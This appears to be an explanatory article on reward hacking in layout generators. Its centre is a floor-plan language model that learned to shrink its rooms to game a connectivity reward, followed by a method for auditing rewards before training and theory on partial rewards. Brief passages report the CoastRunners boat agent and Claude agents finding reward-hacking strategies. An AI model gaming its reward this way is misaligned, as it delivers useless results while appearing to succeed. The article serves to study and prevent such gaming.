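# How a layout generator games a connectivity reward, and what reward design can prevent

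## Layout generators, partial rewards and degenerate solutions

A layout generator is a model that arranges parts in space, such as the rooms of a flat, the furniture in a room, the tiles of a game level or the components on a chip. Many learn by imitating large collections of existing layouts. Some then go through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each layout and training makes high-scoring layouts more likely. The score is a proxy for the quality of a layout, and in practice it leaves something out. Reward design largely means choosing what the score measures, so that high-scoring layouts are also usable.

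Floor plans are a convenient first example because most people know what a flat should look like. The user supplies a requested room graph, which lists the rooms and the pairs that must connect. Architects call this a bubble diagram and draw each room as a bubble and each connection as a line. *House-GAN++* (Nauata, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes architects putting a client's constraints into such a diagram before they draw the plan itself. The generator must choose the rooms' sizes, shapes and positions, which the graph doesn't specify.

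### From a request to a score

Suppose a user wants a 40-square-metre flat with a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom. The two required connections are living room to bedroom and living room to bathroom. One good layout has a living room of 6 by 4 metres, with a bedroom of 4 by 3 metres above its left end, a bathroom of 2 by 2 metres above its right end, and a door from the living room into each.

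Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a large language model to do this in text, with both the request and the answer in JSON, a format of named fields. The request gives the number of rooms, the total area, the type and size of each room, and the graph. The answer gives an identifier, an area and a polygon (a list of corner coordinates) for every room and door. The stated area can differ from the polygon's actual area, so any score based only on the stated area is trivial to satisfy. Luo, Lara and colleagues (2024), in *DStruct2Design*, measured the difference between the two for the rooms a model generates.

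To score the connections, a program has to derive a graph from the shapes in the plan. The stricter method uses doors. *Unified Vector Floorplan Generation via Markup Representation* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2026) represents a plan as room polygons and door lines, and counts two rooms as connected if an interior door joins them. *ResPlan* (Abouagour and Garyfallidis, 2025), a dataset of 17,000 plans, gives a separate label to rooms that only share a wall. Doors make up 54.2 per cent of the links in that dataset and shared walls 35.2 per cent, so the distinction affects a large part of the graph.

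The looser method uses distance. *House-GAN* (2020) treats two rooms as connected when their bounding boxes are less than 8 pixels apart. Luo and colleagues kept an 8-pixel threshold for plans from RPLAN, a collection of about 80,000 real homes used in most of this research. *MSD* (2024), a benchmark built on Swiss apartment buildings, uses a distance rule for generated plans because their door locations are unreliable. Under that rule, two overlapping rooms have a distance of zero, so they count as connected.

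In the example flat all three rooms touch, so a distance rule adds a link between the bedroom and bathroom even though no door connects them. The extra link is harmless if the same rule also produced the request, as it did for Luo and colleagues. But if the rule is used in a reward, a generator can satisfy many requests by placing rooms on top of one another.

Once the program has both graphs, it measures how much they differ. The usual measure is graph edit distance, which *HypergraphFormer* (2026) defines as the cheapest sequence of edits that turns one graph into the other. An edit inserts or deletes a room or a connection, or substitutes one for another with the same label. In symbols,

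GED(g₁, g₂) = min Σⱼ c(oⱼ),

where o₁, o₂, … are the edits in a sequence that turns g₁ into g₂, c(oⱼ) is the cost of one edit, and the minimum runs over all such sequences.

Suppose the generator puts the bathroom door in the wrong wall, so that it opens into the bedroom instead of the living room. The rebuilt graph has the links living room–bedroom and bedroom–bathroom. Repairing it takes two edits, deleting bedroom–bathroom and inserting living room–bathroom, so the distance is 2 if each edit counts as 1. If the generator omits the bathroom door, one insertion is enough and the distance is 1. A bathroom that nobody can enter therefore scores better than one reached through the bedroom, which suggests that the distance only loosely reflects what a resident would want.

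Floor-plan papers report this distance as Compatibility. Lower is better, and 0 means the two graphs match exactly. Lara and colleagues turn the same comparison into a connectivity reward between 0 and 1, where 1 means an exact match.

The connectivity reward doesn't depend on lengths or areas. If every wall and door in the example flat were shrunk to a tenth of its length, the living room would measure 60 by 40 centimetres and the bathroom 20 by 20. The graph would not change, so the distance would still be 0 and the reward would still be 1.

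### Sample, score, reinforce

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a generator that can already produce plausible layouts. Lara and colleagues first trained theirs to reproduce real plans, and that version is the reference model. Each training step then samples several layouts for one request, scores them, and adjusts the generator to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The scoring program returns only one number per layout, which doesn't show which door was wrong.

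Lara and colleagues used GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others in its group. Each one gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

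Lara and colleagues sampled four layouts per request, while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. Suppose four versions of the example flat earn rewards of 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.65. The squared deviations average 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25.

| Layout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
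| C | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

(Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four. The advantages then shrink to about 1.21 and 0.17, with the same signs and order.)

The update raises the probability of A a lot and of B slightly, and lowers the probabilities of C and D to compensate. Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

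An advantage measures only how a layout's reward compares with the others in its group. If the four rewards had been 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the best layout would have had an advantage of 1.73 despite its low reward, more than the perfect layout A received above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases, because a small standard deviation inflates the advantage. If all four layouts earn 1.0, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the generator no further training signal, whether the rooms are full size or tiny.

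When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in that output the same advantage. In a floor plan written as text, the coordinates that made a room too small therefore get the same advantage as the coordinates that put its door in the right place.

### What the reward leaves out

A partial reward, such as the connectivity reward, measures only some of the requirements a layout must meet. An unmeasured constraint is a requirement that the designer has but the reward does not check, such as a bedroom large enough for a bed. Building rules add more of these constraints. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) cites the International Residential Code, a US model code, which sets a minimum horizontal dimension of 7 feet (about 2.1 metres). Lara and colleagues added further terms to their reward but still described the result as "necessary but not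 sufficient for architectural validity and usability". The expanded reward has no term for circulation, escape routes, accessibility, daylight, structure or local building codes.

I would not call a partial reward a mistake in itself, since nobody has a formula for a good flat.

In real plans the measured and unmeasured requirements also tend to go together, because an architect who connects the right rooms usually makes them big enough too, but this need not hold in generated plans. Shao set a limit on room proportions for each room type so that 5 per cent of real RPLAN plans would fail. The failure rate was 33.7 per cent for plans from House-GAN++, a generator trained without reinforcement learning. Compatibility barely predicted which plans from House-GAN++ and its predecessor would pass the full set of checks, with a predictive value within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for guessing. The limits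 are a convention, and Shao did not test whether the rejected rooms could hold furniture, but the result shows that good connectivity can occur without good room proportions even before anyone optimises for connectivity.

A degenerate solution scores well on the partial reward in a trivial way that violates constraints the reward doesn't measure. The flat shrunk to a tenth of its size is an example of geometric collapse, a kind of degenerate solution in which parts shrink or pile up.

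Training may not find a degenerate solution even when one exists. The tiny flat and the full-size flat both earn 1.0, so the update favours neither. The generator starts to drift towards small rooms if they get the connections right more often than large ones do, because small-room layouts then score above their group's average more often. Something similar happened to Lara and colleagues, whose generator shrank its rooms when connectivity was its only reward.

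Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is much older than the floor-plan work. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. DeepMind (2020) used the race to show how rewarding intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best. More recently, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, records that agents running Claude Opus 4.6 discovered reward-hacking strategies during a research task.

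### Failures that look similar

A generator can produce bad geometry because it lacks skill, without gaming its reward. Lara and colleagues first tried a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which often got stuck repeating the same values for the corners of a room, making the polygons useless. They solved this by using a more capable model with 70 billion parameters. A more capable model does not fix a degenerate solution, and may even reach it sooner. The reward usually separates the two cases, since a layout that fails for lack of skill tends to score badly, while a degenerate solution scores well.

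Errors in the scoring code or its data are a different problem from degenerate solutions. Some door shapes in the ResPlan dataset cover two doors, and a program that creates one graph node per shape merges them, so a sound plan can get the wrong graph. *ModRes* (2026), a cleaned version of the dataset, fixes this by splitting each door shape with more than four corners into two rectangles. Correct code does not remove a degenerate solution, because the tiny flat does have the doors the user requested. The two problems overlap if a generator trains against a faulty scorer, because it can learn to produce whatever the fault overrates. Even then, the first step is to fix the scorer.

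Mode collapse is a loss of variety. A generator with mode collapse might return nearly the same flat for every request, though that flat might be pleasant to live in. Geometric collapse concerns size and position, and it can occur even when the output is varied, as in a thousand different plans made of cupboard-sized rooms. The word has another meaning in Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that game developers use to fill a grid with tiles. There, a cell "collapses" when the algorithm settles on one of the tiles that the rules still permit, which is a normal step in the algorithm.

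## The floor-plan generator that shrank its rooms

Lara and colleagues wanted a generator that respects room sizes as well as connections. The best-known earlier models accept only a bubble diagram, and House-GAN and House-GAN++ produce plans with no real-world scale. They had not planned to study reward hacking, but during the work their generator collapsed into making tiny rooms, which they recorded in an appendix on approaches that didn't work.

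### Training on real plans, then on rewards

All the plans in RPLAN come from homes in Asia. The dataset stores each plan as a small image whose channels mark boundaries, room types and individual rooms. Lara and colleagues converted the images into polygons measured in metres and used the interior doors to derive each requested room graph. They discarded any plan whose graph was disconnected or whose rooms lacked valid polygons, which left about 70,000 plans with five to eight rooms.

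They also considered adding synthetic houses from ProcTHOR, a program that draws an outer shell and subdivides it into rooms. Many of those houses had a bathroom that connected a kitchen to a bedroom, or a bedroom reachable only through other bedrooms. A connectivity reward would not penalize such a house if the requested connections were taken from the house's own doors. They left ProcTHOR out, so their judgement about good layouts influenced the model through its data rather than through a reward.

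Each request gives a room's area, or its height and width if the room is rectangular. The fixed instructions before every request tell the model that its "top priority" is to keep rooms from overlapping, and that exactly one door must bridge each requested connection.

Training then ran in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct learned to reproduce real plans token by token. The loss for one plan is

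L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the real plan, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. This stage took up to four hours on 24 high-end GPUs. The loss is low when the model predicts real plans well, but it contains no geometry, so a slightly wrong coordinate costs about the same whether or not it pushes one room into another. The resulting plans looked plausible but still had overlapping rooms, which is why Lara and colleagues added a second stage.

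That stage used GRPO with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04. Every 100 steps they scored the model on 200 validation requests, and they kept the version with the highest reward. That was usually the first one they checked, at step 100, after two hours at most. Choosing a version by its reward is reasonable if the reward is sound, but it favors the version that games the reward best if the generator is gaming it.

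### Two sentences about a failure

At first the connectivity reward was the only reward. Lara and colleagues write that the model "quickly learned to game this objective" and "collapsed geometry into tiny rooms so that the reconstructed adjacency matched the prompt". Compatibility, the field's usual measure of connectivity, fell almost to zero, which is a nearly perfect score. But the rooms didn't match the requested areas, and the plans became less realistic.

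The account is two sentences long. It includes no room sizes, no exact Compatibility score, no picture of a collapsed plan and no count of the training runs that ended this way. The volunteers who judged realism saw only plans from the final model.

In the final version of the reward, any plan with overlapping rooms earns zero. Lara and colleagues don't say whether that rule already applied when the rooms shrank. This is the most important missing detail, because the cause of the collapse could depend on it.

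Without the rule, shrinking the rooms must have helped the connections directly. This is plausible because the rooms in a real flat fill the floor, so moving a wall to get one door right also changes the room on the other side. Tiny rooms leave empty floor around them, so the generator can put each one next to the doors it needs without changing the others.

With the rule in force, small rooms would have had another advantage, because they are much easier to keep apart. For 37 per cent of eight-room requests, even the best of the supervised model's ten plans contained an overlap. Shrinking the rooms would have been a quick way to stop earning zeros, and the connectivity reward would not have prevented it. The appendix's wording suggests that connections were the cause, but it doesn't rule out overlap. If overlap was the cause, a check meant to keep plans valid helped produce the collapse.

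It is also unclear whether the KL penalty applied in that run. If it did, a coefficient of 0.04 was too weak to hold the rooms at their normal size. Repeating the experiment would take fairly little compute, because the reinforcement learning stage takes about two hours on 28 GPUs. Someone could run it with and without the overlap rule and record the average room size during training.

### How a tiny room passes the connectivity check

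Whether tiny rooms earn the reward depends on how the scoring program rebuilds the room graph, which Lara and colleagues describe only in general terms. The evaluation code for *HouseDiffusion* (Shabani, Hosseini and Furukawa, 2022), the model they treat as the state of the art, shows one method, but Lara and colleagues may use a different one.

For each door and each room, the *HouseDiffusion* code divides the area the two shapes share by the area they cover together. The door counts as touching the room if this ratio is above 0 and below 0.2. An interior door then links the two rooms with the highest ratios. The score is the number of missing requested links plus the number of extra links.

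This procedure doesn't check a room's size in metres. It also never compares one room with another, so it can't detect overlapping rooms. The upper limit of 0.2 does restrict how small a room can be relative to its door. Suppose a door is 80 centimetres wide and 20 deep and lies half in the bathroom and half in the living room. If the bathroom is 80 centimetres wide and 50 deep, it shares 0.08 square metres with the door, and together they cover 0.48. The ratio of shared to total area is 0.17, so the link counts, although the bathroom is too small to use. At a depth of 40 centimetres, the ratio reaches 0.2 and the link no longer counts. A generator could avoid this limit by shrinking the doors along with the rooms, because the ratio doesn't depend on scale.

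This is a sensible way to evaluate a model that imitates real plans, since such a model is unlikely to draw a bathroom too small to use. A generator trained to maximise the score may draw one if that raises its score.

### The final reward

The final reward is zero if the output is not valid JSON or if any rooms overlap. For every other plan y, it is

R(y) = ½ r_conn(y) + ½ r_TA(y).

The first term, r_conn, is the connectivity reward. The second is the total-area reward,

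r_TA(y) = max(0, 1 − |A(y) − A*| / A*),

where A(y) is the total area of the generated plan and A* is the total area in the request. A plan of 36 square metres for a 40-square-metre request has an area error of 0.1 and earns 0.9 on this term. If its connections are all correct, its reward is 0.95.

The flat shrunk to one-tenth scale covers only 0.4 square metres, so its total-area reward is 0.01 and its overall reward is 0.505, down from 1.0 under the connectivity reward alone. A full-size flat with the right total area scores higher even if most of its doors are wrong. However, the new term constrains only the total area, not how it is divided among the rooms.

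Lara and colleagues give no exact formula for r_conn, so a reader can't work out how many square metres of error lower the reward as much as one wrong door. They found that equal weights worked well and left other weights to future work.

The paper also doesn't specify whether A(y) is computed from the polygons or taken from the stated areas. If it is taken from the stated areas, the new term would be trivial to satisfy. Volunteers later found the drawn plans about as realistic as real ones, so the rooms probably had sensible proportions.

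### What reinforcement learning improved

Lara and colleagues tested the model on a room count it had not seen in training. For the eight-room test, for example, they trained the model on plans with five, six and seven rooms, then gave it 1,000 requests for eight-room plans.

Most of the improvement came from imitating real plans. With three worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama averaged 6.89 connection errors per eight-room plan. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 0.41, and reinforcement learning to 0.15. The team also tried prompting GPT-4o, o3 and QwQ-32B, which are all old models now, and none consistently produced valid plans.

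The table shows each measure before and after reinforcement learning. Overlap is the share of plans in which any rooms overlap. Per-room area error is the average percentage by which a room's area is above or below the requested area. Lower is better for every measure.

| Rooms | Overlap | Compatibility | Per-room area error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% → 3% | 0.02 → 0.01 | 10% → 11% | 8.60 → 8.96 |
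| 6 | 14% → 5% | 0.04 → 0.02 | 10% → 12% | 7.59 → 8.79 |
| 7 | 23% → 9% | 0.17 → 0.10 | 9% → 12% | 6.79 → 7.79 |
| 8 | 37% → 13% | 0.41 → 0.15 | 8% → 10% | 6.44 → 6.96 |

Averaged over the four tests, overlap fell by 65 per cent and Compatibility by 56 per cent. The overlap result is more impressive in practice. In eight-room plans, reinforcement learning removed the overlap from roughly one plan in four, while in five-room plans the improvement in Compatibility was one fewer connection error per hundred plans.

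Lara and colleagues conclude that these gains "do not come at the expense of size accuracy", but per-room area error rose in all four tests, which suggests a small loss of accuracy. FID, which measures how far the drawn plans differ statistically from real ones, also rose in all four. With 1,000 test requests, the uncertainty in each average area error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain the two-point rise at eight rooms. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so luck in training might explain it.

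The effect is modest. In a 12-square-metre bedroom, the difference between an 8 and a 10 per cent error is about a quarter of a square metre, which few residents would notice. The direction is more interesting, because per-room area and FID, which were held out from both the reward and the selection of outputs, got worse in every test while overlap and Compatibility improved.

The area error is also unsigned, so it doesn't show whether the rooms became slightly too small or slightly too large. Some of the original shrinkage may remain under the new reward. An average signed error would show whether it does, as would the total-area error, which makes up half the reward but isn't reported.

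### Ten attempts against one

The main claim is that Compatibility is at least 94 per cent lower than with existing methods. The final figures support "at least", although the abstract of Lara and colleagues' earlier NeurIPS version has "up to". For flats with eight rooms, the score falls from 2.5 for *HouseDiffusion* to 0.15, a 94 per cent reduction, and it falls by a larger percentage for smaller flats.

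The comparison is uneven, however, because Lara and colleagues sampled ten plans for every request and kept the one with the smallest overlap, using Compatibility to break ties. They took the competing scores from the earlier publication, and the *HouseDiffusion* code averages over all the plans it generates without selecting among them. Their study of the sampling budget shows how much the extra samples contribute at eight rooms. The second column from the right compares each score with the published 2.5.

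| Plans sampled per request | Overlap | Compatibility | Reduction from 2.5 | Per-room area error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1.89 | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.15 | 94% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.02 | 99% | 9% |

With one attempt each, the advantage over *HouseDiffusion* shrinks from 94 per cent to 24 per cent. In this study, Lara and colleagues discuss the step from 10 samples to 100 but not the step from 1 to 10, where Compatibility falls by 1.74.

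Compatibility is used as a tie-breaker, and it decides most of the selections. About 74 per cent of single plans have no overlap, so a typical group of ten contains several plans tied at zero. The procedure therefore amounts to discarding the plans with overlaps and choosing the remaining plan with the best Compatibility score, which is the number in the headline.

More sampling helps much less with overlap. All ten plans contain overlaps in 13 per cent of requests, and with a hundred samples, all hundred still do in 10 per cent. If every plan had an independent 26 per cent chance of overlapping, all ten would overlap in only about one request in 700,000. The model evidently fails on some requests almost every time, so drawing more plans for them mostly wastes computation.

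Using ten attempts can reasonably be defended, because the selection needs only the generated plans and the requested graph, which the user has already supplied. A working product could do the same with about ten times the computation for generation. The 94 per cent is then a fair description of the whole system, but it is weak evidence of the reward's effect. To judge that effect, readers would need the supervised model's Compatibility with a single sample, which Lara and colleagues don't report. Every before-and-after comparison in their results uses the best of ten.

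Selecting for Compatibility could also favour tiny rooms, for the same reason that training on it did. The budget study shows no sign of this, since the area error stays at 9 or 10 per cent from one sample to a hundred. Presumably the final generator produces too few collapsed plans for them to be selected.

Another difference is that *HouseDiffusion* receives only the bubble diagram, while the newer model also receives room sizes from a real plan with the requested connections. Those sizes guarantee that at least one good layout exists and give some information about it, which may have helped the newer model's Compatibility and FID. At eight rooms, its FID was 7.0, compared with 9.5 for *HouseDiffusion*.

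The connectivity result also depends somewhat on the format of the request. When Lara and colleagues replaced the JSON with sentences built from three templates, eight-room Compatibility rose from 0.15 to 0.37, while room sizes and overlap barely changed. They suggest that the sentences made the connections more ambiguous.

### What the volunteers judged

To measure realism, Lara and colleagues recruited 40 postgraduate students with no experience of designing floor plans. Each student compared ten pairs of plans, one real and one generated from the same bubble diagram. A vote for the generated plan scored +1, a vote for the real one −1, and a tie 0. The average was 0.028. Earlier studies reported scores of −0.19 for HouseDiffusion and −0.52 for House-GAN++.

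A score near zero means that the students had no overall preference for the real plans. The average alone doesn't show whether this came from many ties or from equal numbers of votes each way. The instructions also left "realistic" undefined and told the students that doors were placed "pretty arbitrarily", even in the real data. That comment steers attention away from the doors, which determine the connections.

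Architects might have judged the plans differently. When Nauata and colleagues tested House-GAN++ in 2021, they asked ten amateurs and ten architects to compare layouts, then interviewed the architects. The architects objected to layouts where a person had to cross several rooms to reach the kitchen or living room, and said a layout should not contain tiny rooms. Five years later, the connectivity reward produced a generator that made such rooms.

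Nobody could see some of these problems in a picture without a scale. If every room and door shrank by the same factor and the drawing filled the same frame, the collapsed flat would look identical to the good one. The volunteer test is better at catching rooms that are out of proportion with one another.

Lara and colleagues caution that good scores do not show that a plan complies with building codes or is ready to build. They recommend automated checks for the requirements their reward leaves out, then review by architects and engineers. They also propose adding rough measures of circulation and daylight to the reward. Daylight may be difficult to add with existing data. Nauata and colleagues learned from architects that window placement depends heavily on sunlight and neighbouring buildings, and the public datasets of the time recorded neither.

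## Finding the degenerate layout before training

Lara and colleagues discovered the tiny rooms by training a generator and looking at its plans. The problem follows from what the connectivity reward measures, whichever generator trains on it, so a designer can find it before training by drawing a few layouts by hand and running the scoring program on them.

Designers often skip this step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Eight of the research groups explained how they designed their reward, and all eight adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training.

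### Auditing a reward on paper

The audit has four steps.

1. List every requirement the layout must meet, including those that seem too obvious to write down.
2. Mark the ones the reward measures.
3. For each term in the reward, list the changes to a layout that leave the term's value the same. Try scaling, stretching, deleting, duplicating and stacking.
4. Combine the most harmful of these changes in one layout, draw it, and run the scoring program on it.

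Take a flat of 50 square metres, with a living room of 20, a kitchen of 12, a bedroom of 10 and a bathroom of 8. The living room must connect to each of the other three rooms, and no other pair may connect. A rectangular plan 7.5 metres wide can meet the request. The living room runs along the bottom and is about 2.7 metres deep. The other three rooms stand side by side above it, each 4 metres deep. The kitchen is 3 metres wide, the bedroom 2.5 and the bathroom 2. Each of these three rooms has a door to the living room.

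Suppose the connectivity reward is the only term, and the scoring program treats two rooms as connected when an interior door joins them. The reward then measures whether the plan has the right four rooms and the right three connections. It doesn't measure whether the rooms have the requested areas, are wide enough to use, or overlap, or whether the flat has windows and a front door. The table shows how different changes to the sound plan affect the score.

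| Change | Effect on the flat | Connectivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Divide every length by ten | Total area falls from 50 to 0.5 square metres | 1 |
| Make everything ten times wider and a tenth as deep | The bedroom keeps its area but measures 25 metres by 40 centimetres | 1 |
| Resize the rooms separately | The living room takes 47 square metres and leaves 1 for each other room | 1 |
| Slide the bedroom 1.5 metres over the kitchen | 6 square metres belong to both rooms | 1 |
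| Delete the front door | Nobody can get in | 1 |
| Add a second door from living room to kitchen | Some wall space is lost | 1 |
| Delete the bathroom | One room and one connection are missing | Below 1 |
| Add a second kitchen | There is one room too many | Below 1 |

The sliding bedroom keeps its score because each room still has a free stretch of wall for its own door. The second door doesn't change the score if the program records only whether two rooms connect, not how many doors join them. The equivalent of the sliding bedroom in chip design is a stack of components, which makes the wires between them very short.

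Some changes that don't change the score are harmless, so the audit still needs someone to judge which ones matter. For example, few residents would mind if the designer rotated or mirrored the flat, though some might care which rooms get the sun.

Of the changes in the table, scaling does the most damage for the effort it takes. Dividing every length by ten divides every area by a hundred, so the living room covers 0.2 square metres, the kitchen 0.12, the bedroom 0.1 and the bathroom 0.08. The kitchen measures 30 by 40 centimetres, about the size of a sheet of A3 paper. The rebuilt graph stays the same, as it did for the smaller flat earlier.

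A little notation shows why a better comparison formula would not help. Let g(y) be the graph that the program rebuilds from a layout y, let g* be the requested graph, and let h be the formula that compares them. The reward is

r(y) = h(g(y), g*).

If a change T leaves the rebuilt graph the same, so that g(T(y)) = g(y), then r(T(y)) = r(y) for any h. Even if a designer increases the penalty for a missing door or replaces the edit distance with another measure, the tiny flat will still score the same as the full-size one. To give them different scores, the program has to measure something that the graph leaves out. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an evaluator compresses many features into one score and so gives whole classes of different behaviour the same score.

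For this flat, the requested graph puts no limit on the rooms' areas. A layout that divides a rectangle into smaller rectangles is area-universal if those rectangles can take any areas without changing how they fit together. *Area-Universal Rectangular Layouts* (Eppstein, Mumford and colleagues, 2009) proves that every tree (a connected graph with no loops) has an area-universal layout in which each pair connected in the tree shares a wall. The requested graph is a tree with the living room at its centre, and the plan above is one of these layouts, so the living room can take 47 of the 50 square metres. The other rooms are then 2.5 metres wide and 40 centimetres deep, which still leaves room for a door.

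Some graphs do restrict areas. If the request fixes exactly which rooms share a wall and which do not, the choice of layouts is much narrower. Eppstein and colleagues cite a graph found by Rinsma in which one room cannot be arbitrarily large compared with the others. *Area-universality in Outerplanar Graphs* (2026) examines which structural conditions leave areas free in a family of graphs that includes Rinsma's. But these restrictions concern only the rooms' relative sizes, so a designer can still shrink the whole plan without changing which rooms touch.

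### Comparing two layouts

It is more revealing to compare the tiny flat with a full-size flat that has a small mistake, such as a bathroom that opens off the bedroom. Many people live in flats like that, but the full-size flat scores below 1, so the tiny flat scores higher.

Knox and colleagues recommend this kind of test because people can often say which of two outcomes is better even when they can't put a number on either. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven scored the crash higher.

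The eight checks separate definite faults from warnings. A requirement missing from the reward is a warning, because meeting it doesn't change the score. The tie between the tiny flat and the sound one is an example. A reward that contradicts a clear human preference has a definite fault, as when the tiny flat scores higher than the full-size flat with the misplaced door.

Hand-made checks have limits. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers self-driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward. It describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Layouts are easier to check because each one is a single static drawing instead of a long sequence of events. A designer can also automate part of the work by applying each change in the table to a thousand real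 plans and rescoring them, but the audit will still miss any change that nobody thought to include.

### Why indifference does not shrink rooms by itself

A reward that ignores size pushes a generator towards small rooms only if small-room plans score better on average than full-size ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the familiar route to reward hacking, in which a bad output scores higher than the best one, but here the tiny flat only ties with the best output.

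Even so, a moderate difference in success rate between the two kinds of plan can change the generator quickly. Suppose a plan earns 1 if all its connections are right and 0 otherwise, and that small-room plans succeed 90 per cent of the time and full-size plans 60 per cent. Suppose also that only 1 per cent of the generator's plans have small rooms at the start. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each kind of plan by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100 per cent. The ratio of small-room to full-size plans grows by half each round, because 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Small-room plans make up 37 per cent of the total after ten rounds and 97 per cent after twenty. If both kinds succeeded equally often, the small-room share would stay at 1 per cent.

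GRPO updates a generator differently, but in the same direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that an incomplete score does not make hacking inevitable. The optimiser must also be able to exploit what the score omits, and simply keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough, even if nothing in the process represents the scorer's weakness.

Lara and colleagues did not measure what favoured small rooms in their generator, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

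Small rooms are easier to keep apart than large ones. Two square rooms with sides of length a, placed at random on a large floor of area F, overlap if their centres are less than a apart in both directions. The probability of this is about 4a²/F, ignoring the edges. On a floor of 100 square metres, two rooms with 3-metre sides overlap about 36 per cent of the time, and two with 30-centimetre sides about 0.36 per cent. A trained generator does not place rooms at random, so the true difference is probably smaller. The difference could still matter without a rule against overlap, if overlapping rooms caused errors in the program that assigns doors to rooms.

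The graph test may also have a distance tolerance. Suppose it treats two rooms as connected when they are less than 10 centimetres apart, and the generator leaves a gap of 50 centimetres between the bathroom and the living room. If the layout shrinks to a tenth of full size, the gap is 5 centimetres and the test no longer detects the mistake. A tolerance would favour shrinking only up to a point. In the sound plan the kitchen and the bathroom are 2.5 metres apart, so at less than a twenty-fifth of full size they would count as connected too, which adds an edit. If a tolerance were the cause, rooms should settle at some small size instead of shrinking indefinitely.

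Random drift is a third possible explanation for the shrinking rooms, but it fits the floor-plan experiment less well than a systematic pressure toward smaller rooms. Room sizes can drift when the reward doesn't depend on them, but they are as likely to grow as to shrink. Drift also tends to be slow, and the generator in the experiment collapsed quickly.

A designer can look for such a pressure before reinforcement learning starts. One way is to sample many plans per request from the reference model and check whether those with smaller rooms score higher. The reference model's room sizes stay close to the request, so this detects only the initial pressure. Another way is to shrink the rooms in plans with wrong connections and score the plans again. If the scores rise, the scoring program itself favours small rooms.

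A bad layout can also harm training without earning the top score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that training can stall near a bad output that scores above the generator's current average but below the best output. A tiny flat with one wrong door could have this effect early in training, when most full-size plans have two or three wrong doors.

### When leaving something out drives it down

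Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which optimising a partial reward is bound to damage whatever the reward omits. In their model, a person cares about L qualities of the world, and a machine optimises a proxy that depends on only J of them. The main assumptions are these:

- The person always benefits from more of any quality, and the proxy always rises with each of the J qualities it includes.
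- All the qualities draw on a shared resource. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every quality.
- Each quality k has a lower limit, bₖ.
- The machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state s*, every omitted quality is at its lower limit, so s*ₖ = bₖ. If some omitted quality were still above its limit, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a quality in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so s* could not have been the final state.

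The paper's example is a content recommendation system with four qualities: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5, which reaches that limit and gives a utility of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no quality can fall below zero, the system raises those two to about 7.07 each and cuts the others to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

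An omitted quality can reach its minimum without much harm if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem covers the severe case, in which utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name. The lower limit of an omitted quality has to be low enough, and it must be impossible for any quality to grow or fall without end while the overall result stays both feasible and acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns can guarantee the latter condition: as a quality grows, each further unit of resource spent on it benefits the person less, and the benefit tends towards zero. (They also need some technical assumptions about how the benefits and costs add up.)

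Some layout rewards fit this model well. For example, if the flat's outer walls are fixed and the reward is the area of the living room, every square metre the living room gains must come from the kitchen, the bedroom or the bathroom. The theorem therefore applies, and those three rooms shrink to the smallest size the generator can draw.

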